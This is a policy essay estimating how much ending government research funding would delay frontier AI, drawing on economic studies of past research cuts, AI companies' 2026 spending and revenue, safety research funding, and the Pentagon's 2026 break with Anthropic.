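There is a stronger case that the 2025 suspensions did harm, because they stopped research that had little to do with pandemics. NTI, an organisation that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters, supported parts of the executive order but warned that it threatened research the country needs to protect itself (*Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*). Allen Segal of the microbiologists' society told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training rather than prohibit work on detecting and treating disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). More training would reduce the human mistakes that worry Lipsitch but not eliminate them.

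Critics also expect the penalties to discourage work that the policy allows. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that she thought the policy was intended to "put a chill" on all kinds of infectious disease research. A university that receives $200 million a year in federal life-science money could lose up to $1 billion over five years if officials decided that it had broken the rules. Its administrators would have little reason to defend a scientist's borderline $500,000 project, even if they believed it was safe.

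## What studies of many fields find when public research money falls

Economists have compared large numbers of research programmes, some of which gained or lost money for reasons that had little to do with their promise. Most of these studies cover American universities and medical research. They find that researchers publish fewer papers within about three years of a cut, but that effects on company patents, medicines and productivity often take a decade or more to appear.

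### University researchers after a sudden cut

Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, looked for federal research programmes whose funding fell by at least 40 percent in one year and later recovered. They excluded programmes with large changes in the two years before, which left 61. Agencies often make such cuts because they are short of money, sometimes after Congress has reserved funds for something unrelated. The cuts probably weren't caused by changes in a field's scientific promise, which is unlikely to vanish and return within three years.

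They followed about 1,300 people who had drawn most of their money from the programmes that were cut, and 16,700 who had relied on 210 programmes with no such cut. The records came from 22 universities between 2001 and 2017 and covered everyone a grant paid, including students. They then compared the changes in the two groups. Furman and colleagues made a similar comparison for stem cells, but with only one or two comparison fields.

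The method works only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the cuts. Their federal funding did move in parallel before the cuts, which supports that assumption but doesn't prove it.

| Outcome for an affected researcher | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Federal research money | 28% lower |
| Research money from all sources | 14% lower |
| Private money, in fields that had any | 29% higher |
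| Papers | 15% lower |
| Chance of joining a brand-new high-tech company | about 80% lower |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | about doubled |
| Chance of working at a university | about 30% lower |

The figures for new companies and patents look dramatic partly because both are rare. In an ordinary year, only about 2 researchers in 1,000 were at a brand-new high-tech company. With so few cases, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about a seventh to a fall to zero. The estimate for papers is more precise but still rough, and covers only biomedical journals.

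The cuts also changed the kind of research people did. Papers on basic science fell by 26 percent, while papers that patents later cited rose by 29 percent. The additional patents tended to attract few citations, and more of them belonged to companies. In over 40 percent of cases where a company owned a patent, that company had also funded the research. Federal grants usually leave scientists free to publish their results or start a business with them, but industry contracts give the sponsor broad rights. Withdrawing government money may therefore put some research under private control, where outsiders learn less about it.

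These results also give a rough value for *r*, the replaced fraction. The average researcher received about 80 percent of their funding from the federal government, so losing 28 percent of that would remove about 22 percent of the total. The total fell by 14 percent, which suggests that other money replaced a little over a third of the loss. The rise in private money alone would cover less than a fifth of the loss.

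The effects of the cut lasted longer than the cut itself. The programmes recovered in less than three years, but the affected researchers' federal funding stayed lower. In the meantime, students joined other projects and some teams found company sponsors.

### Grants that narrowly won or lost

Another method uses the element of chance in how NIH awards grants. Committees of scientists rank applications within a subject, such as cell signalling. Each NIH institute, such as the one for cancer, then merges the rankings and funds applications in order until its budget runs out. Quirks in the merged ranking can decide which applications near the cut-off are funded.

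*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) tests whether research areas that won more grant money by luck later produced more company patents, using grants awarded from 1980 to 2005. Suppose two areas each have five equally good cancer applications near the funding cut-off, each costing $2 million. On average, each area should win half the money it applied for, or $5 million. If one wins three grants and the other two, the first has gained $1 million by luck and the second has lost $1 million.

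An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Half of those patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was meant to address, so a cut to cancer research may also harm patients with other illnesses.

Azoulay and colleagues counted company patents across the whole research area, including those that cited no NIH-funded work. If companies would have paid for the same research anyway, extra public money would have changed who paid without raising this total. The total rose with NIH funding, which suggests that companies would not have paid for all of this research themselves.

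Azoulay and colleagues found that public money raises patenting, while Babina and colleagues found that losing it does. The studies counted different patents: Babina and colleagues counted those on which the university researchers themselves were inventors, and Azoulay and colleagues counted those by any company that drew on the field. A scientist who loses a federal grant may patent more for a new sponsor, even as other companies get less published research to build on. When Azoulay and colleagues looked only at patents held by the grant winners themselves, they too estimated that more public money went with fewer patents, but the estimate was too imprecise to mean much.

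### Which drugs used research that a smaller NIH would have dropped

In 2025 Azoulay and three other economists asked in *Science* what would have happened if NIH had been 40 percent smaller from 1980 to 2007. They identified the lowest-scoring 40 percent of its grants and looked for links to drugs approved between 2000 and 2023. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* and the Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) give these results for 557 drugs:

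| Link to the grants NIH would have dropped | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges support from such a grant | 14 | 2.5% |
| At least a quarter of a patent's citations are to research from such grants | 65 | 11.7% |
| A patent cites at least one paper from such research | 286 | 51.4% |

The last figure has received the most attention, but it does not mean that half of these drugs would not exist without public funding. A patent can cite a paper its inventors hardly needed, and another funder might have paid for the work. The study traces connections and, unlike the previous two, has no comparison group to show what happens without the money. The middle figure is a better guide to heavy dependence, though its threshold of a quarter is arbitrary.

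The study also misses some losses. It covers only small-molecule drugs, which are often pills, and leaves out vaccines, gene therapies and medical devices. It cannot trace a drug back to research that led to it through several later discoveries, or count the scientists who would never have been trained. A real government might also cut grants by subject or politics instead of cutting the lowest-scoring ones, which could end some of the best grants.

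### Public research and the productivity of the whole economy

Clancy, who co-wrote the *Science* study, points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that results from one programme may not hold for public research in general. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) tried to measure the effect on the whole American economy. They examined 257 large changes to the research budgets of five agencies between 1947 and 2019, about two-thirds of them increases.

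Budgets often change in response to the economy, which could produce a false link between research and growth. For each change, Fieldhouse and Mertens read speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why the government acted. They set aside 46 changes that responded to short-term economic conditions, such as the extra money for NIH in the 2009 stimulus. They kept changes made for other reasons, such as putting a man on the moon, and adjusted for earlier trends in productivity, private research and share prices.

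They then followed *total factor productivity*, which measures how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and capital. For civilian research, a budget increase that eventually added 1 percent to the stock of government-funded research raised productivity by about 0.2 percent after 15 years. Productivity changed very little in the first several years, and the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. They estimate that each dollar added to the stock of civilian research raises yearly output by roughly $1.40 to $2.10.

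They found no clear effect from defence research. Much of it is secret, and most of the money goes to developing particular products. This result does not show that ARPA's early support for AI was unproductive, since much of that money went to open university research, which is unusual for defence spending.

Companies spent slightly more on research after the government increased its own spending. If cuts have the opposite effect, private spending would fall slightly too, and *r* for the whole country would be zero or slightly negative. This is compatible with the partial replacement in the university data, because a company that sponsors a scientist who has lost a federal grant may be giving less to someone else.

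These estimates need some caution because the data cover 74 years, fewer than five separate 15-year periods. The method also treats the effect of a cut as equal and opposite to that of an increase. Babina and colleagues found some support for this at universities, where sudden increases had roughly the opposite effects to cuts, though the results were noisier.

### How long a cut takes to reach products

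| What changes | When the change appears |
|---|---|
| Researchers' own patents | from the second year after a cut |
| Papers | from the second or third year after a cut |
| Patents citing NIH-funded research | within ten years for about 20% of grants from 1980–85, and for nearly 40% of those from 1991–95 |
| Business productivity | 8 to 15 years after a budget change |

Even after 20 years, fewer than 5 percent of NIH grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug. Drug development is slow partly because it requires long clinical trials, so the delay is probably shorter in fields where people can use a result immediately.

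Funding cuts take effect slowly because several delays add up. Many grants last for years, and in the university data, cuts affected only researchers who had not won a new award shortly before. Research then takes time to finish and publish. Companies can also keep using what scientists have already published.

A field's existing stock of research keeps the effect of a funding cut small at first. Suppose a field has accumulated 100 units of useful knowledge and adds 10 a year, until a cut reduces the yearly addition to 6. After one year the field has 106 units instead of 110, a difference of less than 4 percent. After five years it has 130 instead of 150, a difference of about 13 percent.

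Cutting basic research is therefore a poor way to slow new products within two or three years. A government can shorten the first delay by stopping grants that are already running, but it can't take back published results. The delay also makes mistakes hard to notice. Officials could end a valuable programme, see little harm while they are in office, and leave their successors with a loss that new funding would take another decade to make up.

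### Gun injury research after 1996

Gun injury research had few funders besides the government. In 1996 Congress passed the Dickey Amendment, a rider that barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". The rider did not forbid research on gun injuries, but according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, people treated it as a ban, and Congress also cut the CDC's budget by exactly the amount it had been spending on that research. By 2011 Congress had applied similar wording to the National Institutes of Health.

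The uncertainty probably discouraged more work than the wording did. Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues write in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* that CDC officials and researchers did not know what they could study. One researcher told The Trace (2022), a news organisation that covers gun violence, that writing about firearms might put an entire university unit's funding at risk.

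Federal spending on the subject averaged less than $500,000 a year from 2005 to 2015, according to The Trace (2024). Some scientists turned to foundations, state governments or their own salaries, which paid for small studies but not for major data collection or clinical trials. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* notes that the Justice Department's research institute kept funding studies of policing and crime. Those studies address different questions from medical research on preventing injuries.

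Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes*, estimated how far the field had fallen behind. They compared the leading causes of death in the United States with the research money and papers devoted to each, and used the pattern to predict what gun violence would receive. MPR News (2017) reported the results:

| | Predicted from deaths | Observed | Observed as a share |
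|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | $1.4 billion | $22 million | 1.6% |
| Papers | 38,897 | 1,738 | 4.5% |

The shortfall in papers was smaller than the shortfall in funding, so gun researchers produced nearly three times as many papers per dollar as the pattern predicted. This fits a field that relied on cheap studies. However, the rider did not cause the whole gap. Governments do not fund research strictly by the number of deaths, so gun violence might have received less than its predicted share even without the rider.

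Counts of papers over time are a better test. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found that the number of papers rose at first, fell for a decade starting around the end of the 1990s, and then rose again. The decline began soon enough after the 1996 rider to be a plausible result of it. But the recovery started well before federal money returned on a large scale, so other things affected the field too, perhaps including public attention to mass shootings.

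In 2019 Congress approved $25 million a year for gun violence research, split equally between the CDC and NIH. It kept the rider but clarified that research was not prohibited. From 2020 to 2022 NIH awarded more than $100 million and the CDC another $49 million, according to HealthDay's *U.S. research into gun violence is growing, thanks to new federal funding*. That is roughly $50 million a year, about ten times the yearly average for the five years before 2020. The number of clinical trials rose 90 percent between 2017–19 and 2020–22.

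Researchers responded quickly once money was available, but the field had gone more than twenty years with very little funding. No industry needed the research to sell a product, and the small funders that stepped in could not support expensive work.

### What the cuts of 2025 and 2026 have done so far

The new money for gun research soon became less secure. In 2025 the Trump administration made the CDC lay off more than 2,400 employees, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Firearm Injury Prevention. The violence prevention division lost an estimated three-quarters of its staff, and dozens of people left the unit that runs the national database of gun deaths and injuries.

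By May 2025, NIH had reportedly ended more than 2,100 grants across medical research, worth about $9.5 billion, according to ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). These terminations were separate from the proposed cut to its 2026 budget, which Congress rejected. The $9.5 billion may overstate what research lost. If it is the grants' full value, scientists had already spent part of it, and NIH could award some of the remainder to others.

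Federal agencies also lost many of their own scientists. Ginexi (2026) told a House committee in *Ginexi Written Testimony* that between 2025 and January 2026, the agencies lost eleven researchers with doctorates in science and technology for every one they hired. The net loss was more than 4,000, according to an analysis by *Science*. NIH lost the most, with 1,112 departures, and 13 of its 27 institutes and centres had no permanent scientific leader.

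These figures count people leaving government jobs. Some may have retired, and others may be doing research at a university, at a company or abroad. Ginexi argues that their expertise will not return when the budget does. The university data partly support this, since many researchers there had still not recovered their funding years after a brief cut. Measuring a brain drain would require following individual scientists to their next jobs. Applications for posts abroad would show only that people were thinking of leaving.

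The losses in medicines and economic growth are still forecasts. If the whole $9.5 billion disappeared from research, companies would file about 2,600 fewer patents over the following decades, based on an estimate of 2.7 patents for every $10 million. But that estimate comes from grants from 1980 to 2005 that were near the funding cut-off, and the terminated grants may have been better or worse. If the number of papers falls as slowly as it did after the earlier cuts, a decline caused by the 2025 terminations would begin to appear in 2027 or 2028. It could come sooner, because NIH stopped projects already under way.

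## Who pays for frontier AI and what a research cut would reach

Private money pays for nearly all the work of building frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The US government still funds a good deal of AI research, much of it at universities. If it stopped, the universities would lose a lot, but the companies building frontier models would hardly be affected at first.

### Counting the private money once

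The largest figures are for capital spending, which covers buildings, chips and other equipment. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up five companies' forecasts for 2026, which came to as much as $828 billion. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. That is not far below the $937 billion that NCSES reported for all American research and development, public and private, in 2023.

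That comparison overstates how much is spent on research, however, because the $828 billion also pays for Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets, and many of the new chips will be used to answer customers' requests instead of training new models. But the spending is growing fast. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four largest spenders spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

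OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, rent much of their computing power from companies like these. They pay for it with money from investors and, increasingly, customers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, August 2026) put the two companies' combined revenue at $105 billion a year, up from $30 billion at the start of 2026.

Anthropic also sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. The sale was for 980 million shares, or $81.3 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that existing shareholders were selling 23.6 million of those shares, and they keep that money. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the company itself would raise about $79.4 billion, and that seven partners, including Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, would buy another $26 billion of stock.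 SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June.

Adding these figures would count many dollars several times. Suppose Google invests $1 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic uses it to rent Google's chips, and Google spends the rent on more chips. The same billion appears as an investment, as Anthropic's computing bill and as Google's capital spending. Customers' payments would also be counted more than once, because Anthropic pays much of its revenue to its suppliers.

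| Measure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by five companies, 2026 forecast | up to $828 billion | equipment and buildings for every business they own |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2026 | $105 billion a year | customers' payments |
| Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 | $79 billion, plus $26 billion from partners | money to spend over several years |
| Anthropic's computing bill, third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | research and serving customers |

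The best measure of private spending to compare with research grants is what a developer itself spends on research. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

The bill then more than doubled. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Other figures support this estimate. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts computing costs at 58 percent of that quarter's revenue, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the revenue at $16.8 billion, which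 implies computing costs of $9.7 billion. If research still takes at least half, Anthropic is spending about $20 billion a year or more on computing for research, not including scientists' salaries.

The cost of one leading training run is harder to establish. *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful' Blunder on AI* (Duffy and Elbaum, 2025) cites older estimates of $170 million for a Meta model and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anthropic spent enough on research computing in the first half of 2026 to pay for more than 20 runs at Gemini Ultra's price. Companies also use this computing for experiments, so the total does not show what a current run costs, but the budget could easily cover a billion-dollar run.

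### When the government paid for most of it

The federal government provided roughly 70 percent of the money for university research in computer science and electrical engineering from 1976 until at least the late 1990s, according to the National Research Council. Over half of the computer science graduate students at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon received federal support. Federal agencies also paid for most of the research equipment these departments bought.

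In that period a cut could have done great damage. Federal funding for computer science research rose from less than $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995, a continuous rate of about 13 percent a year. By the formula given earlier, a permanent 70 percent funding cut would have delayed a university field growing at that rate by about nine years. Companies were unlikely to replace the lost funding in AI. Several had started AI research in the 1960s and scaled it back when they realised that products were many years away.

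However, the 70 percent covers only universities, so it can't be compared directly with the government's share of frontier AI today. Federal agencies may still fund most university computing research. The larger change is that companies now do so much AI research themselves. A university group with a government grant and a good computer could once work at the front of the field, but it now can't realistically buy the computing power that a leading model requires.

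### A delay of about two weeks

Agencies disagree about what counts as AI research, so there is no agreed figure for federal spending on it. In the mid-2020s, civilian agencies reported roughly $3 billion a year, and unclassified defence research added perhaps $2 billion. The calculation below assumes $5 billion a year and leaves out the contracts and tax breaks that companies receive.

Let *F* be the federal money and *P* the private money. The public share *s* is *F*/(*F* + *P*). If the government stops paying and nobody replaces any of the money, the formula for the delay simplifies to

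ln(1 + *F*/*P*) / *g* years.

If OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX each spend as much on research computing as Anthropic, *P* is $100 billion a year. The true figure could easily be half or double that. Spending on computing has been tripling every year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic (You). Tripling makes *g* about 1.10.

With these numbers, federal money makes up 4.8 percent of the total. Ending it would delay the growth in spending by 16 days (ln(1.05)/1.10 years).

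The next table varies both the federal and private figures. The middle column is the main estimate. The left-hand column counts only Anthropic's research computing as private AI research. The right-hand column uses all the capital spending and its slower growth of 84 percent a year.

| Federal AI research each year | Private spending of $20 billion | Private spending of $100 billion | Private spending of $828 billion |
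|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 2.4 months | 16 days | 4 days |
| $15 billion | 6 months | 46 days | 11 days |
| $50 billion | 14 months | 4.4 months | 5 weeks |

The $50 billion in the bottom row is far above any plausible budget, since it is more than a quarter of everything the federal government spent on research and development in 2023. But grants pay for open research that every company can read, so a public dollar may advance the field more than a dollar spent inside one company. If each public dollar were worth ten private ones, $5 billion would count as $50 billion, and the bottom row would apply, with a delay of 4.4 months in the middle column.

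The estimate also depends on how fast private spending grows. If it grew by only 20 percent a year, the 16 days would become about three months. Growth could slow that much if investors lose patience. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, four of the five large spenders spent more cash than their businesses generated in the third quarter, and on 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of worries about this spending. If the five companies cut their capital spending by a tenth, they would remove about $83 billion, more than 16 times the assumed federal research budget.

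If others replaced a third of the lost money, roughly as they did in the university data described earlier, the delay would fall from 16 days to 11. The companies could afford to replace far more. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, enough to pay the assumed federal budget for 26 years, though it had also committed to buy about $800 billion of computing.

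Hutcheson argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, based on Anthropic's expansion, that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. Fitzgerald gives an example of a different obstacle, late deliveries. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion, as much as the assumed federal budget for AI research, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

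### Students, salaries and shared computers

A cut would immediately affect people who work at universities. In March 2025, Goldman interviewed Kyunghyun Cho for *Trump's budget cuts threaten AI research, top scientists warn*. Cho is a computer scientist at New York University whose earlier work contributed to the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Universities sometimes pay only 5 to 10 percent of their researchers' salaries, and grants, mainly from the NSF and NIH, cover the rest. Cho's doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers also depended on grants.

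Cho was talking about a plan to cap "indirect costs", the part of a grant that pays for buildings, maintenance and support staff. Such a cap is not specific to AI, but it could affect AI researchers because they use the same buildings as everyone else. It could also reduce money from other funders, because companies and foundations often copy the federal rate when they pay a university's indirect costs. Cho thought some universities might give up research and use tuition fees to pay for teaching.

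Congress can also protect AI while cutting the science around it, and Duffy and Elbaum criticised a House budget bill in May 2025 for doing this. They pointed out that AI depends on work in networking, databases, programming languages and computer security, which a budget may not label as AI. For the same reason, if officials deliberately withdrew only the grants with "AI" in the title, some research useful to AI companies would continue. Scientists would also have a good reason to rename their AI projects, as they did after the 1980s.

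Shared computing would be easy to cut because doing so would take only a few budget decisions. The federal National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) helps academics use computers they could not afford. Duffy and Elbaum give the example of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which provides computing, data and software to thousands of researchers at 200 universities for about $10 million a year, or an average of $50,000 per university. At its average rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $10 million on computing in a little over two hours.

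Losing such a programme would barely change how much computing the world uses for AI, but it could stop many academics from running large experiments. Companies might donate computing to replace some of what was lost, but academics would then depend on the companies whose models they may want to criticise.

A cut could at first help the companies whose work it was meant to slow, because good AI researchers might leave other work, such as a hospital project, to join them. Cho expected a cut to push more people with doctorates into industry, which already offered much higher salaries. Researchers in the university data also left universities more often after a cut.

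### Would safety research suffer more?

Safety researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend and to find out when they will not. Their work includes *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. If public money pays for a larger share of safety research than of work on building stronger models, withdrawing it would slow safety research more.

Suppose safety research doubles every year and government grants provide 20 percent of its funding. If the grants ended and nobody replaced them, safety research would fall nearly four months behind, compared with 16 days for the field as a whole in the main estimate. Four months is a short delay in most sciences, but a company might release a much stronger model in that time.

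There are good reasons to expect a difference in this direction. A company can sell a more capable model but may gain nothing from finding a dangerous flaw in it. Academics can also publish results that embarrass a developer. Many useful safety experiments work on smaller models with openly available weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), so a university group can run them on a modest grant.

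But companies also fund safety research, sometimes because their products would not work without it. A chatbot that ignores instructions, for example, is both unsafe and hard to sell. The companies also have the strongest models, complete records of how they were trained and far more computing power, so some of the most important experiments can only happen there. Charities pay for some independent safety research and might increase their grants after a federal cut. If government provides only 5 percent of the money for safety research, and that research is growing as quickly as the rest of AI, the cut would delay both by the same 16 days.

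Many AI grants fund university research in medicine, farming, robotics or the theory of learning, which has little to do with either safety or frontier models. Ending those grants would mainly deprive the public of the research's direct benefits. I expect a general cut would slow independent safety research more than frontier development, but its effect on all safety research, including the companies' own, could be small.

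The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. Neither builds frontier models, so closing them would not slow AI development, and it might speed up releases slightly by removing a test.

They would also be hard to replace with private money. A company can hire outside testers, but it then chooses and pays them, and they may not have access to the secret information that officials use to judge a threat. An American funding withdrawal would not affect the British institute's budget, though the two governments would have less to share.

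The effect of a withdrawal on CAISI would depend on how Congress or the agencies define it. A rider that denied money for "artificial intelligence research" might cut off testing too. A narrower rider could deny money only for work meant to make general-purpose models more capable, and exempt safety and evaluation. The 2014 pause on funding for some virus research had an exemption, which officials used for 10 of the 21 projects.

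The exemption would need firm definitions. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can improve both its safety and its usefulness, and an applicant would emphasise safety. Defence officials said in 1970 that the right wording could make nearly any project sound military, and AI researchers could probably do the same with "safety". A well-written exemption would still protect evaluators and much interpretability research, so a cut would mainly endanger safety work if it were carelessly designed.

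### People and ideas that companies did not pay for

The 16-day calculation leaves out the people and ideas that AI companies get from universities, which are universities' most important contribution to them. Public grants paid to train many of the companies' scientists and supported work on the ideas their models use. A cut could therefore have little effect for several years and then slow AI considerably, as the companies run short of new people and ideas.

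Neural networks are the best example. Pyati describes in *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense* how Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and James McClelland developed them in the 1980s with support from the Defense Department, NIH and the NSF. In 1986 Hinton, Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on *backpropagation*. This method works backwards from a network's mistake to find how much each connection contributed to it, then adjusts the connections to make the mistake smaller. Companies now use it to train their largest models.

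Pyati wrote the article for the Association of American Universities, which wants the government to keep funding its members. But the basic history is well established. Duffy and Elbaum also say that university researchers pursued neural networks for decades while many others dismissed the approach. The National Research Council found a similar pattern across computing, where more than half of the papers cited in patent applications acknowledged government funding.

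The same history also shows how long a research cut can take to affect industry. Neural networks did not transform the AI industry until the 2010s, more than 25 years after the backpropagation paper. If the government had withdrawn all support in 1986, a company trying to sell AI in 1990 would hardly have noticed. Foreign funders might also have kept the research going, since Hinton moved to the University of Toronto. The National Research Council warns that history cannot show what would have happened without federal money.

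A shortage of people could arrive sooner than a shortage of ideas, because a doctorate takes about five or six years. Suppose a cut today has no effect for five years, and AI research then runs 10 percent slower because companies cannot hire enough good scientists. The field would be six months behind ten years after the cut, and a year behind after 15. Both delays are much longer than 16 days, but they would come too late to help someone who fears what AI might do in the next three years.

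Companies could pay to train people themselves. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, supporting 10,000 would cost $1 billion a year, or about 2.5 percent of Anthropic's current annual spending rate on computing. But a student one company pays for may go to work for a rival, so each company has a reason to let somebody else pay. The National Research Council describes the same difficulty with basic research, whose results are often too broad for one firm to keep for itself.

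Very large companies are partly an exception, because they can use discoveries in many products and can wait longer for a return. AT&T and IBM paid for basic research when they dominated their markets, and Microsoft and Intel increased theirs as they grew. The richest AI developers could do the same, but they might keep more of the results secret, which would slow their competitors and outside safety researchers.

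AI's growing role in its own development further weakens the argument about talent. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's central business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Frontier developers already use AI for much of their programming. If their systems can eventually do most of the research as well, they may replace the graduates lost to a funding cut before anyone notices a shortage.

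That plan could also run into trouble if AI systems become very good at improving present methods without finding the next important one, or if companies run out of affordable chips and need a more efficient approach. Duffy and Elbaum argue that the next great change could come from anywhere, including a university researcher who is about to lose a grant. In that case, ending public research would slow AI more than any figure in the table suggests. But nobody could know beforehand which grant mattered, and the delay might begin 20 years after the decision.

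Withdrawing government research funding is a poor way to slow frontier AI over the next few years, and its effect over the next few decades is unpredictable. The cut would also slow medicine, computer security and other fields that use the same people and ideas, and those fields would lose money long before the leading AI companies lost anything important.

### China's different mix of public and private money

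China's leading AI developers include private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the state does not pay for everything there either. But it has more ways to support them. State funds invest in chipmakers, local governments subsidise computing, and officials can press companies and banks to follow national plans. Public and private money are often hard to tell apart.

A withdrawal by the Chinese government could therefore matter more than an American one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state paid for 40 percent of a field whose spending grew by 50 percent a year. If nobody replaced the money, the delay would be about 15 months. The length of the delay depends heavily on the public share and the rate of growth. A Chinese government that wanted to slow AI would also have little need to cut funding, because it could order the companies to stop.

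Ending American grants would not change Chinese research spending. Rebecca Willett and Henry Hoffmann, computer scientists at the University of Chicago, warned in 2025 that other countries were catching up by rapidly increasing government-funded research. Chinese universities could hire researchers who lost American grants, and Chinese companies could hire the students those researchers trained.

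## Contracts, tax breaks and other public money that AI companies receive

Governments also support AI companies by buying their products, exempting data centres from taxes, subsidising chip factories and lending money to power plants. Most of these sums are small compared with what the companies earn or spend. The best test so far of how losing government support affects an AI company came in 2026, when the US Defense Department ended its relationship with Anthropic and the company's revenue kept growing quickly.

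### Government customers

In 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's was a two-year agreement to integrate AI into the department's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at just under $17 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $200 million in about 26 hours. The four agreements together are worth at most $800 million, about 0.1% of the $828 billion that the five largest companies are forecast to spend on capital in 2026.

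Civilian agencies pay even less in some cases. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to make Claude available to all three branches of government for $1. OpenAI made federal agencies a similar offer. Both companies presumably cared more about gaining government users than about revenue.

Some public money reaches AI companies outside these agreements. For instance, a defence contractor may build Claude into software it sells to the Army and pay Anthropic from what the Army pays. But the AI companies' other customers are mostly private, so the companies depend on the government far less than Thinking Machines did.

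### The Pentagon breaks with Anthropic

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for some military work, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could kill without a person making the decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for how much surveillance AI would make possible.

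On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Within a week the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies had begun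 cancelling or suspending their use of Anthropic's products.

When the government stopped buying Claude, it withdrew its own money, as in the earlier cases. Hegseth's order to contractors went further, because it also tried to cut off money from private customers.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. In August she ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for its criticism of the government. She also found that the supply-chain law did not authorise a ban on all business with defence contractors. But she agreed that the department could choose its own AI supplier.

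The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the judges refused to suspend the designation made under the second law. They described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would.

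Each side had a serious argument about whether the military could rely on Claude. Writing for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The appeals court's majority also thought that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The restrictions on surveillance and weapons existed only in the contract. Anthropic replied that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it, and Judge Lin found that the government had offered no evidence to the contrary.

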